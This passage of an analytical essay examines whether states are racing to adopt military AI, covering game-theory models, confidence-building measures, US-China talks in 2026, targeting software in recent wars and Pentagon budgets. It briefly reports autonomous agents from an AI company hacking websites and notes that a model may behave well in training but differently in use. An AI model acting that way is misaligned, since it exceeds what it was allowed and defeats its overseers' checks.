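Much of the dispute between the scientists and their critics is about which game the states are in. The signatories of the 2015 letter expected AI weapons to spread to terrorists and dictators and leave almost everybody worse off, which fits the stag hunt. If Payne is right that a small lead could be decisive, arming alone is very attractive, which fits the prisoner's dilemma. Official statements can't settle the dispute, because both games rank mutual restraint above mutual arming, and a government in either one could sincerely call for joint limits. Its actions would be better evidence if it were certain that its rival had stopped, but rivals in AI are never that certain of each other.

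The answer may also differ by use. A government might want drones even if its rival had none, but still prefer that nobody automate the launch of nuclear weapons.

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma understates the prospects for restraint between states that face the same choice every year. Suppose a government expects its rival to arm permanently once it discovers any cheating. Each year of secret arming gains the cheat one point (4 instead of 3), and each year after discovery loses it one (2 instead of 3). If the rival finds out within a year, cheating is a net loss for any government that looks more than two years ahead. If the rival needs ten years, cheating is much more attractive. The ease of hiding software therefore matters a great deal, even to governments that plan far ahead.

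### Racing and safety precautions

These games leave out how carefully each side builds its systems. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes that choice in a model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

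A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each of *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But if it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to its risk of disaster, for an average loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), or complete precautions if the result is above 1.

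The next table gives results from the model's formulas with μ set to 1. At that value, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible lead in capability.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

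In the model, more enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

Surprisingly, teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities. If all capabilities are known, the leading team takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, which is often small. Secrecy may still drive arms races, because the model starts with teams already racing and so doesn't show whether more openness would have stopped them from starting.

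Military AI differs from this race because it has no single finish line and because an unreliable weapon can lose its owner a battle, which gives armies selfish reasons to test what they buy. Horowitz expects operators to use AI only if it is at least as effective or reliable as what they already have. The model fits better where the harm would fall on other people or come only in a rare crisis. A nuclear warning system with poor safeguards, for example, may work well enough day to day and fail only in a crisis.

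Hurry has already affected how officials talk about procedure. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth described barriers in areas including testing and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He may have meant faster testing rather than less of it, but a team in the model would find it hard to test faster without testing less.

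### Whether belief in a race helps to cause it

A government that thinks an arms race is inevitable will prepare for one, which gives its rival a reason to race too and may convince the rival, perhaps wrongly, that mutual restraint was never possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this objection about AGI. They argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. If a race hasn't begun, nobody can be certain that a rival will join it. Official language has hardened since then, at least about military AI, which makes this part of their case less reassuring.

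They also rework a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a side that holds back alone gets 0. They cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. They cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because the winner might not gain a large enough lead to dominate. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their case for restraint therefore depends on the claim that one side's choice changes the other's.

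If one state's restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back, restraint can be the better choice even in the original prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the rival has an 80 per cent chance of holding back if it sees restraint, but only a 20 per cent chance if it sees arming. Restraint is then worth 2.6 on average and arming 2.4. In this game, restraint is better only if it raises the chance of the rival's restraint by more than 50 percentage points, which is a lot of influence for one government to have over another.

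People who think adoption is inevitable can reply that no government has that much influence. Companies will go on improving civilian AI whatever officials say about races, and a country with several rivals would have to influence all of them. Restraint in software is also hard to see, so it may not reassure anybody. But rivals can easily hear a speech about dominance, so even a government that can't prove its restraint can avoid talking publicly about a race.

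Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a government should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and would rather the government try to influence its rival through agreements or perhaps deterrence, including threats to sabotage the rival's AI projects.

Their objection seems much stronger for some military uses than for others. Jamming gives Ukrainian engineers a reason to make drones more autonomous even if nobody mentions an arms race. A government deciding whether to automate part of its nuclear forces has less direct experience to guide it, so its beliefs about what its rival is building will matter more.

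## The case for accepting military AI and limiting its dangers

People who expect governments to adopt military AI regardless can still try to make it less dangerous by focusing on the uses most likely to start or widen a war. Geist (2016) argued for this in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists a year after the open letter on autonomous weapons. He thought AI research had such long-standing ties to defence that an arms race was already well under way, and that the remaining task was to manage it.

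He also thought that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not involve weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Software that finds mobile missile launchers would be one example, and the ban that the 2015 signatories wanted would not have covered it.

Geist still hoped for arms-control agreements. He wanted AI researchers to help lay the foundation for them by monitoring new weapons technology, developing a "security culture" and preparing for informal "Track II" diplomacy, in which experts from rival countries talk without representing their governments. Saying that a race can't be stopped may encourage governments to join it, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about AGI, but most of Geist's advice would be sensible even if the race could be stopped.

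### How confidence-building measures work

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as advance notice of an exercise, that makes rivals less likely to misread each other while both keep their weapons.

Washington and Moscow developed such measures after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. As War on the Rocks recounts, they set up a hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

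The usual model for rules on military AI is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, sometimes making mock attacks or colliding. The agreement set rules for captains' conduct without limiting the size of either navy. Captains had to keep far enough away to avoid collisions, and they could not aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The two sides also had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that would endanger ships or aircraft, and they met every year to review how the agreement was working.

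A captain could tell whether the other side was complying without boarding its ships, because he could see whether a destroyer's guns were pointing at him. Each navy also had a selfish reason to comply, since a collision could sink one of its own ships.

Governments can easily abandon voluntary measures, though. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks concludes that such measures are unlikely to deter an aggressor, but that a sudden departure from expected behaviour could give early warning of aggression.

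### Rules for drones and their owners

Horowitz, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, and colleagues have proposed similar measures for AI. These measures include notice of tests, rules of conduct for autonomous craft, areas closed to them, shared testing standards, and hotlines for incidents.

The rules of conduct are closest to the 1972 agreement. Two navies could agree, for instance, that an uncrewed boat must stay 500 metres from any warship. Neither would have to inspect the other's software, because each could measure the distance with its own radar. Software might keep to a fixed distance more reliably than an aggressive captain. But a captain can break the rule to avoid a fishing boat and apologise by radio, whereas programmers would have to foresee such cases.

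Areas closed to autonomous craft, such as the waters around a missile-submarine base, would be harder to police because nobody can tell from outside whether a person or an algorithm is steering. Horowitz raised the same problem about the Reaper drone. Closing the area to all uncrewed craft would solve this, but armed forces would then have to give up using remotely piloted craft there too.

A government can tell a rival when and where it will test a swarm of drones, so that the rival's radar crews don't mistake the swarm for an attack. This reveals little about how the drones work. Sharing testing standards is riskier. A government benefits if its rival's weapons malfunction less often, since a malfunctioning weapon might hit its forces by mistake. But advice that keeps a rival's drones from firing on the wrong ship could also make them better at hitting their intended targets.

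### Red lines and a hotline

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals about the danger that an AI system might interfere with one country's nuclear command network, leaving its government minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the interference. Both have taken part in a dialogue, convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019, that is much like the diplomacy Geist recommended.

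According to The Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argued that AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure should be allowed only if a human orders them. Jiang proposed red lines against AI attacking nuclear command systems autonomously or deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. The red line on using nuclear weapons builds on a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi. He also wanted protections for energy, finance and healthcare networks.

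Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments could not use the term to justify different levels of autonomy. Without one, a government could claim human control whether an officer approves every attack or only switches a system on in the morning.

His last proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

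A hotline can help even if governments sometimes lie on it. Suppose a government finds an AI intruder in its nuclear network and thinks a deliberate attack and an accident equally likely. To use made-up numbers, its rival would call to explain after 90 per cent of accidents, and would call with a false explanation after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks. The chance of a call is then 45 per cent from accidents plus 15 per cent from attacks, or 60 per cent in all. The government can reason as follows:

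- if a call comes, the chance of a deliberate attack is 15/60, or 25 per cent;
- if no call comes, the chance is 35/40, or 87.5 per cent.

In the first illustration of Schelling's model, a government strikes if it puts the chance of being attacked above 40 per cent. With that threshold, a call would persuade it to wait, and silence would make it more likely to strike. A call would have no effect if attackers lied as often as innocent governments told the truth.

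A hotline call may well go unanswered. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. If American officials expect this, they will learn little from silence, and their estimate will stay near 50 per cent. An AI hotline would therefore work much better if a duty officer had permission to say at once that nobody had ordered the operation.

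### The US-China dialogue

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals by Sisson and Jiang, but both took up the subject that month. On 24 September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two countries had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations. At a summit in Washington soon afterwards, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November. The subject was "super intelligence" in the American statement and AI in the Chinese one. War on the Rocks classifies the agreement as a confidence-building measure because it has no verification or enforcement and does not limit what either side may build.

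Many details that would make the channel useful were still undecided. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side. In the Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 expected the November talks to take up similar questions, including how quickly each side must report an incident and what should happen if it doesn't.

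A company could also cause such an incident without any government involvement. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents entered sensitive Chinese infrastructure, American officials might have to find out from the company what had happened before they could reassure Beijing.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to share how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent claimed a much broader agreement, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should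 involve humans, Bessent says*.

This would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but there is little evidence of a firm commitment. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included such a commitment. Chinese state media reported that Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Taken literally, Bessent's wording would allow one officer to approve a campaign in which software then picked a thousand targets.

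The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have been the exchange promised in September. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two sides had confirmed the next dialogue for the 27th. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published after the summit, still gave November as the dialogue's date. Whether the dialogue took place is unconfirmed.

### What AI researchers could contribute

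Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, want AI researchers to take a leading role in studying such problems, which would demand much more of them than signing a pledge.

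The argument for accepting military AI rests on the difficulty of verifying restraint. Inspectors enforcing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that told them apart by their neutron emissions. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for AI. Methods for examining a model's inner workings are too immature to settle a dispute between experts, let alone governments, and a model may behave well during training but differently in use.

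Fujimoto and Benz propose research on which parts of a system, such as its code, training data or logs, rivals could show each other without giving away secrets. They also want to test whether limits on computing power, which inspectors could measure, would make military AI less dangerous. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally. This seems doubtful for small drones, given how little computing the V-Bat needs, but more plausible for large models that help plan campaigns.

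Research could also make a hotline more credible. Fujimoto and Benz point out that a government may be unable to explain why its AI failed or guarantee that it won't fail that way again. They therefore want rivals to agree on how to communicate about such failures before deploying autonomous weapons. Logs that the owner could not secretly alter would make false explanations harder to give. If such logs cut the share of attackers who call with a false story from 30 to 10 per cent in the example above, a government that received a call could put the chance that the attack was deliberate at 10 per cent instead of 25.

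Better tools can't make governments want an agreement. The United States and Russia had decades of experience verifying nuclear treaties, but New START, which limited their warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz accept that the time for AI arms control may not have come, but they think governments can use confidence-building measures in the meantime. Since the research could take years, it makes sense to begin before anyone wants to sign a treaty.

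### Legitimacy and cheating

Supporters of a ban object that rules for using autonomous weapons make the weapons look legitimate. Once navies agree how far an armed robot boat must stay from a warship, it becomes harder to argue that nobody should build one. A government can also point to its code of conduct when others ask for a treaty. War on the Rocks acknowledges the related danger that negotiating confidence-building measures may become an end in itself.

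This objection is persuasive against measures that depend on accepting the weapons, but a state could set up a hotline simply because accidents happen and still press for a ban in the CCW talks. Even with a ban, governments would need other ways to make decision-support systems and many cyber operations less dangerous.

Supporters of adopting military AI worry that only honest countries will follow voluntary rules. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Fujimoto and Benz cite critics of arms control who also argue that openness can reveal weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

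How much an honest government could lose depends on the measure. Under Sisson's proposal, it could still attack a rival's nuclear command network and would lose only the time a person needs to approve the attack. That delay matters little when the attacker chooses the moment, though it could matter more in a fast exchange of cyberattacks. A government that kept its drones out of a rival's submarine waters could lose much more if the rival was using drones to hunt the government's own submarines. But it could probably see at least some of those drones, take them as a warning and stop complying. It would have no such warning if the rival broke a promise about how its software makes decisions.

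## How far armed forces have adopted AI

The signatories of the 2015 letter feared an arms race in AI weapons, while Payne and Horowitz expected governments to adopt military AI whatever scientists said. Armed forces have since used AI in several wars, so there is now a record to check both forecasts against. They regularly use decision-support systems, and Ukraine has drones that can finish an attack without their pilot. There is much less evidence about weapons that choose human targets by themselves.

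### Software that proposes targets

Project Maven began in 2017 with software that recognised objects in drone video. The current Maven Smart System combines battlefield data, identifies targets and speeds up decisions, according to Arab News. The American company Palantir built it, and NATO acquired its own version in 2025.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", which he didn't name, to process large volumes of data. He said the tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

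The United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of that war. Hehir (2026) points out in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that this was more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against ISIS. She wants binding rules on military AI and thinks that people can no longer properly check so many targets. But two large air forces can hit many targets without AI, especially if they have had years to draw up lists.

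The number doesn't show that the checks were hasty, either. If an officer needed five minutes per target (an invented figure), checking a thousand targets a day would take about 83 hours, or one shift each from ten or eleven officers. The United States reportedly aims to manage 1,000 strikes in a single hour, which at that rate would need more than 80 officers checking at once. The important unknowns are how many people checked the targets in Iran and how long they spent on each.

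During the war, an American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The US government has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike. Hehir acknowledges that most accounts blame human error, but she sees the strike as an example of what happens when armed forces act quickly on faulty intelligence. An out-of-date map can mislead people who aren't using AI, but fast software could make such an error more dangerous if it put the wrong building on a target list before anyone had time to check.

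The US government may not always know whether it used AI. According to Hehir, when the Department of War was asked about American strikes in Iraq in 2024 that had reportedly used AI and killed civilians, it replied that it could not determine whether AI was involved. Without records of when AI was used, nobody can compare civilian deaths from strikes with and without it. That comparison would be the best available test of the claim by Arkin and others that machines could make war less cruel.

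Israel's army has reportedly used several such systems in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and Habsora ("the Gospel") proposes buildings to attack. Other software recommends munitions and schedules strikes. According to Arab News, the army's analysts found around 50 targets a year before they had this software, and with it they could find up to 100 in a single day. This comparison exaggerates the change because it sets a yearly total against a daily peak, but the increase was clearly very large.

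The Israeli magazine +972 reported that people made only cursory checks of the targets Lavender generated. The army rejected this account in 2024, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. In both accounts the software informed human decisions, so Lavender counts as decision support. The accounts differ on how carefully people checked the targets, which outsiders can't determine without the army's records of those checks.

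In Ukraine, both sides use AI to process data and select targets. Yuriy Myronenko, a former Ukrainian deputy defence minister, said that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and helped to put targets on a map. Without software, people would probably not watch much of this footage, so in this case AI may be supplementing human review more than replacing it.

### Drones that finish the attack

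The pilot of a small attack drone watches its video and steers it by radio. A jammer can break that link, often in the last stretch before the target, and the drone then usually misses. Engineers can deal with this in at least two ways. They can let the pilot mark a target while the link still works and have the software keep the drone pointed at it, so that a person chooses the target and the software only steers. Or they can build an autonomous weapon, whose software searches the area after the link fails and attacks whatever looks most like a tank.

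Semafor reports that Ukrainian drones can increasingly choose their own targets when jammed, but not how many do so, how often they hit the wrong thing or whether Russian drones do the same. Video of an attack rarely shows whether a person or a program picked the target. Both armies also get around jamming without autonomy by flying drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect.

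Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous, as Just Security points out. A government could remove that limit with an order, perhaps overnight. This makes autonomous weapons harder to count and gives a rival good reason to plan for the most autonomous version.

It is harder to make these systems reliable by issuing orders. Hehir describes a recent US Navy test in which operators lost control of a drone for three minutes and it capsized a tugboat, forcing the Coast Guard to rescue the captain. A single accident is little evidence of how often such things happen, but it does suggest that some of these machines still have trouble with open water in peacetime. A senior American special operations officer has warned that troops must be careful that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

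The 2015 signatories also predicted a black market that would supply autonomous weapons to armed groups. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found that a cell in northern Yemen had tried to use Claude to build guided rockets and missiles, including a ballistic missile with a claimed range of 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic banned the accounts and saw no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. The case is a worrying sign that armed groups want AI as an engineering assistant, but it is not yet evidence of the predicted black market.

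### Weapons that choose human targets

According to Common Dreams, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, said in August 2026 that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". They meant machines targeting humans autonomously. Both organisations have staff in most war zones and strong reasons to publicise a clear case of this, so the word "close" is some evidence that the two leaders did not know of one.

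It is weak evidence, because such a case would be hard to recognise. A drone that loses its radio link can't send back data on what it attacked, and an army that uses such drones has little reason to publicise it. The category also has no clear boundary. Some software looks for people in uniform and so selects humans, and the Red Cross wants to prohibit weapons that do this. Other software looks for tanks, which are objects, although the crew inside will die.

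If armed forces have mostly held back from using autonomous weapons against people, the reasons may be practical rather than a response to scientists' appeals. Soldiers are harder for software to target correctly than tanks because they are smaller, easier to mistake for civilians and able to surrender. A remote pilot can also do the same job cheaply as long as the control link holds. Both reasons would weaken as image recognition improved and better jamming made remote control less reliable.

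### American and British rules

American policy has never required a person to approve each attack. In November 2012, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and an officer might meet that requirement by sending drones into an area that he believes contains only enemy vehicles. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive also set guidelines to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, such as those caused by coding errors, hacking or lost communications.

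The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, adding a working group to help senior officials review proposed weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). When it announced the change, the Pentagon said it was committed to being a transparent leader in responsible policy.

The emphasis has since shifted to rapid adoption. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which led to a dispute with Anthropic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that, according to CSIS's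 *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. He was mainly concerned about soldiers, who would be closest to a weapon that failed.

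There is also a case for making the directive stricter. It defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, by what a single weapon does after someone activates it. Suppose one program finds a target, another assigns a drone to it, an officer approves the match in two seconds, and the drone completes the attack alone. Perhaps no single part of this chain would meet the definition, even though software did everything except approve the match. CSIS therefore wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain as a weapon system. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a similar concern from the Senate, that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate".

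Britain does require humans to choose targets, so the change its officials have been considering would be a larger step. It was still a proposal when Semafor reported it in June 2026, and other NATO countries were debating similar changes. One official justified it by what adversaries would do, but adversaries could make the same argument.

### The $55 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones and the software for coordinating them. The office had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

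Most of the 24,000 per cent increase comes from the way the Pentagon drew up the budget. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, operations, training and maintenance. Much of this money would pay for airframes, fuel and instructors. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems a year earlier. Compared with that figure, which is a fairer baseline, the request quadrupled.

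| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $13.4 billion | Request for autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 |
| $53.6 billion | Request for autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack, fiscal 2027 |
| $21 billion | Separate request for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as uncrewed combat aircraft, fiscal 2027 |
| $1 billion | DAWG's money in the House committee's bill |
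| $3 billion | Additional money for DAWG in the Senate committee's bill |

The administration put the $53.6 billion outside the ordinary budget, in a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The remaining $1 billion for DAWG was presumably in the ordinary request, since the House Appropriations Committee provided that amount.

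Members of both parties had reasons to dislike this. The House committee passed its bill 34 to 27 on party lines, but even its Republican majority called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Congressional Research Service noted that Ken Calvert, who chairs the defence subcommittee, had already told Air Force officials to put their priorities in the base budget or a supplemental request. By August three of the four defence committees had released their bills, and Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) found that none of them dealt with the $350 billion.

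The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill would move nearly $69 billion from the package into regular spending. It contains $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. The senators objected to the package's method of funding because they wanted funding to be stable and predictable. They added money for autonomous systems, but far less than Hegseth had asked for.

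The midterm elections made the larger sum even less likely. Democrats were set to take both chambers, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned of a year-long stopgap budget. In early December Trump insisted that his defence request "cannot be cut!", but reconciliation appeared to have hit a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

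Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon might favour cheap autonomous weapons over more elaborate ones if it does not get the reconciliation funds, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. Autonomous weapons could therefore receive a larger share of a smaller budget.

The Pentagon is also reorganising before it has the money. On 30 September Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The president can create the command himself, but its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation and some of its planned buying powers may need a new law, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. The Senate Armed Services Committee supports a similar command, but the House committee's chairman has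 signalled difficulties. On 1 October the Army's acting secretary called for faster delivery of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal 2028.

### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, who worked with Horowitz on confidence-building measures, argued in 2021 that military AI did not fit the definition of an arms race. In an arms race, rivals usually build up weapons unusually fast in response to each other and spend a substantial share of their military budgets doing so. Armed forces spent very little of their budgets on AI, less than 1 per cent in the United States. Scharre also thought of AI as a general-purpose technology, which armies adopt much as they adopted computers.

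The 2027 request would weaken the first part of Scharre's objection if Congress approved it. The $53.6 billion is about 3.6 per cent of the Pentagon's total request of $1.5 trillion, compared with roughly 1.3 per cent for autonomous systems in the previous year's figures. Adding the $46 billion the administration also requested for government-owned AI infrastructure would bring the share to about 6.6 per cent. Scharre's objection is much stronger when judged by the money the committees have supported. The Senate committee's $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems is under 0.6 per cent of its bill, although the services may have other drone money elsewhere in their budgets.

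Spending is also an imperfect measure of military AI. Treating the full price of drones as AI spending overstates the total, because part of that price covers their bodies and explosives. Spending on AI alone could understate its importance, since an army can copy a good targeting program to every headquarters at little extra cost. Maven, for example, may have changed how the United States fights more than several billion dollars' worth of drones would.

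The American response to rivals' weapons is fairly well documented. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field vast numbers of cheap drones to counter China, according to Defense One (2026). Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reported that Pentagon officials later concluded that American combat drones lagged behind China's, and that Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones. The officials pressed American companies to do more. Anduril, a defence start-up, then began production three months ahead of schedule on self-flying drones similar to ones China had displayed.

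Some of the American record looks less like a race. Replicator was struggling by 2025 because it had no permanent home or steady funding and Congress was unhappy with its progress. The Pentagon dissolved it into DAWG later that year. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney explained the 2027 request by citing the use of drones in Ukraine. An army that copies a weapon it has seen work would probably want that weapon even without a rival, though it may buy the same things as an army that is racing one.

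The evidence about China is much weaker. Beijing does not publish a comparable breakdown of its spending on drones or AI, and the claim that its drones are ahead comes from American officials, whose budget benefits from it. They may be right, but American officials also sincerely believed in the missile gap of the late 1950s, which turned out not to exist. Even a real Chinese lead would not show that China was responding to the United States. Without evidence that it was, it is hard to distinguish a race from two countries adopting the same useful technology.

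Russia and Ukraine fit the term "arms race" better, at least for drones. Ukrainian engineers made their drones more autonomous because Russian jamming defeated remote control, and Whitney said that drones now evolve in weeks, whereas American defence production usually takes years. But those countries are already at war, and armies at war have always adapted to each other. In 2015, people feared a peacetime race among the major powers. The evidence that the United States is in such a race is suggestive, and the evidence for the other powers is thin.

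Scharre was more worried that competition would lead governments to field unsafe systems, which can happen at any level of spending. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a report in October 2026. Four officials said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

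The sample was only ten projects, some at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field, which is partly reassuring because careful testing should find some. It is harder to excuse the understaffing of the office that helps teach the guidelines, which had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest.

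## Whether researchers and companies can withhold AI from armed forces

Governments buy much of their military AI from companies, whose managers and engineers can refuse to supply it. The academics who boycotted SDI and the signatories of the 2018 pledge were counting on such refusals. The usual reply, known as the substitution argument, is that if one company won't do the work, somebody else will, so the armed forces will get the same AI anyway.

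Google and Anthropic have since tested this argument on a larger scale. Google gave up a contract after its staff protested. Anthropic refused two uses of its models and ended up in court against the Pentagon.

### Google and Project Maven

Google helped with image recognition in Project Maven and said the software only flagged images for people to review. In April 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About 4,000 employees, roughly one in twenty, eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

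The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, which was very little to Google, while good AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. In early June managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people.

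The employees had asked for more than that. The principles might have allowed Maven itself, since software that analyses drone video arguably exists to inform people. Pichai also said Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. But in October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with the principles. It also lacked some of the necessary security certifications.

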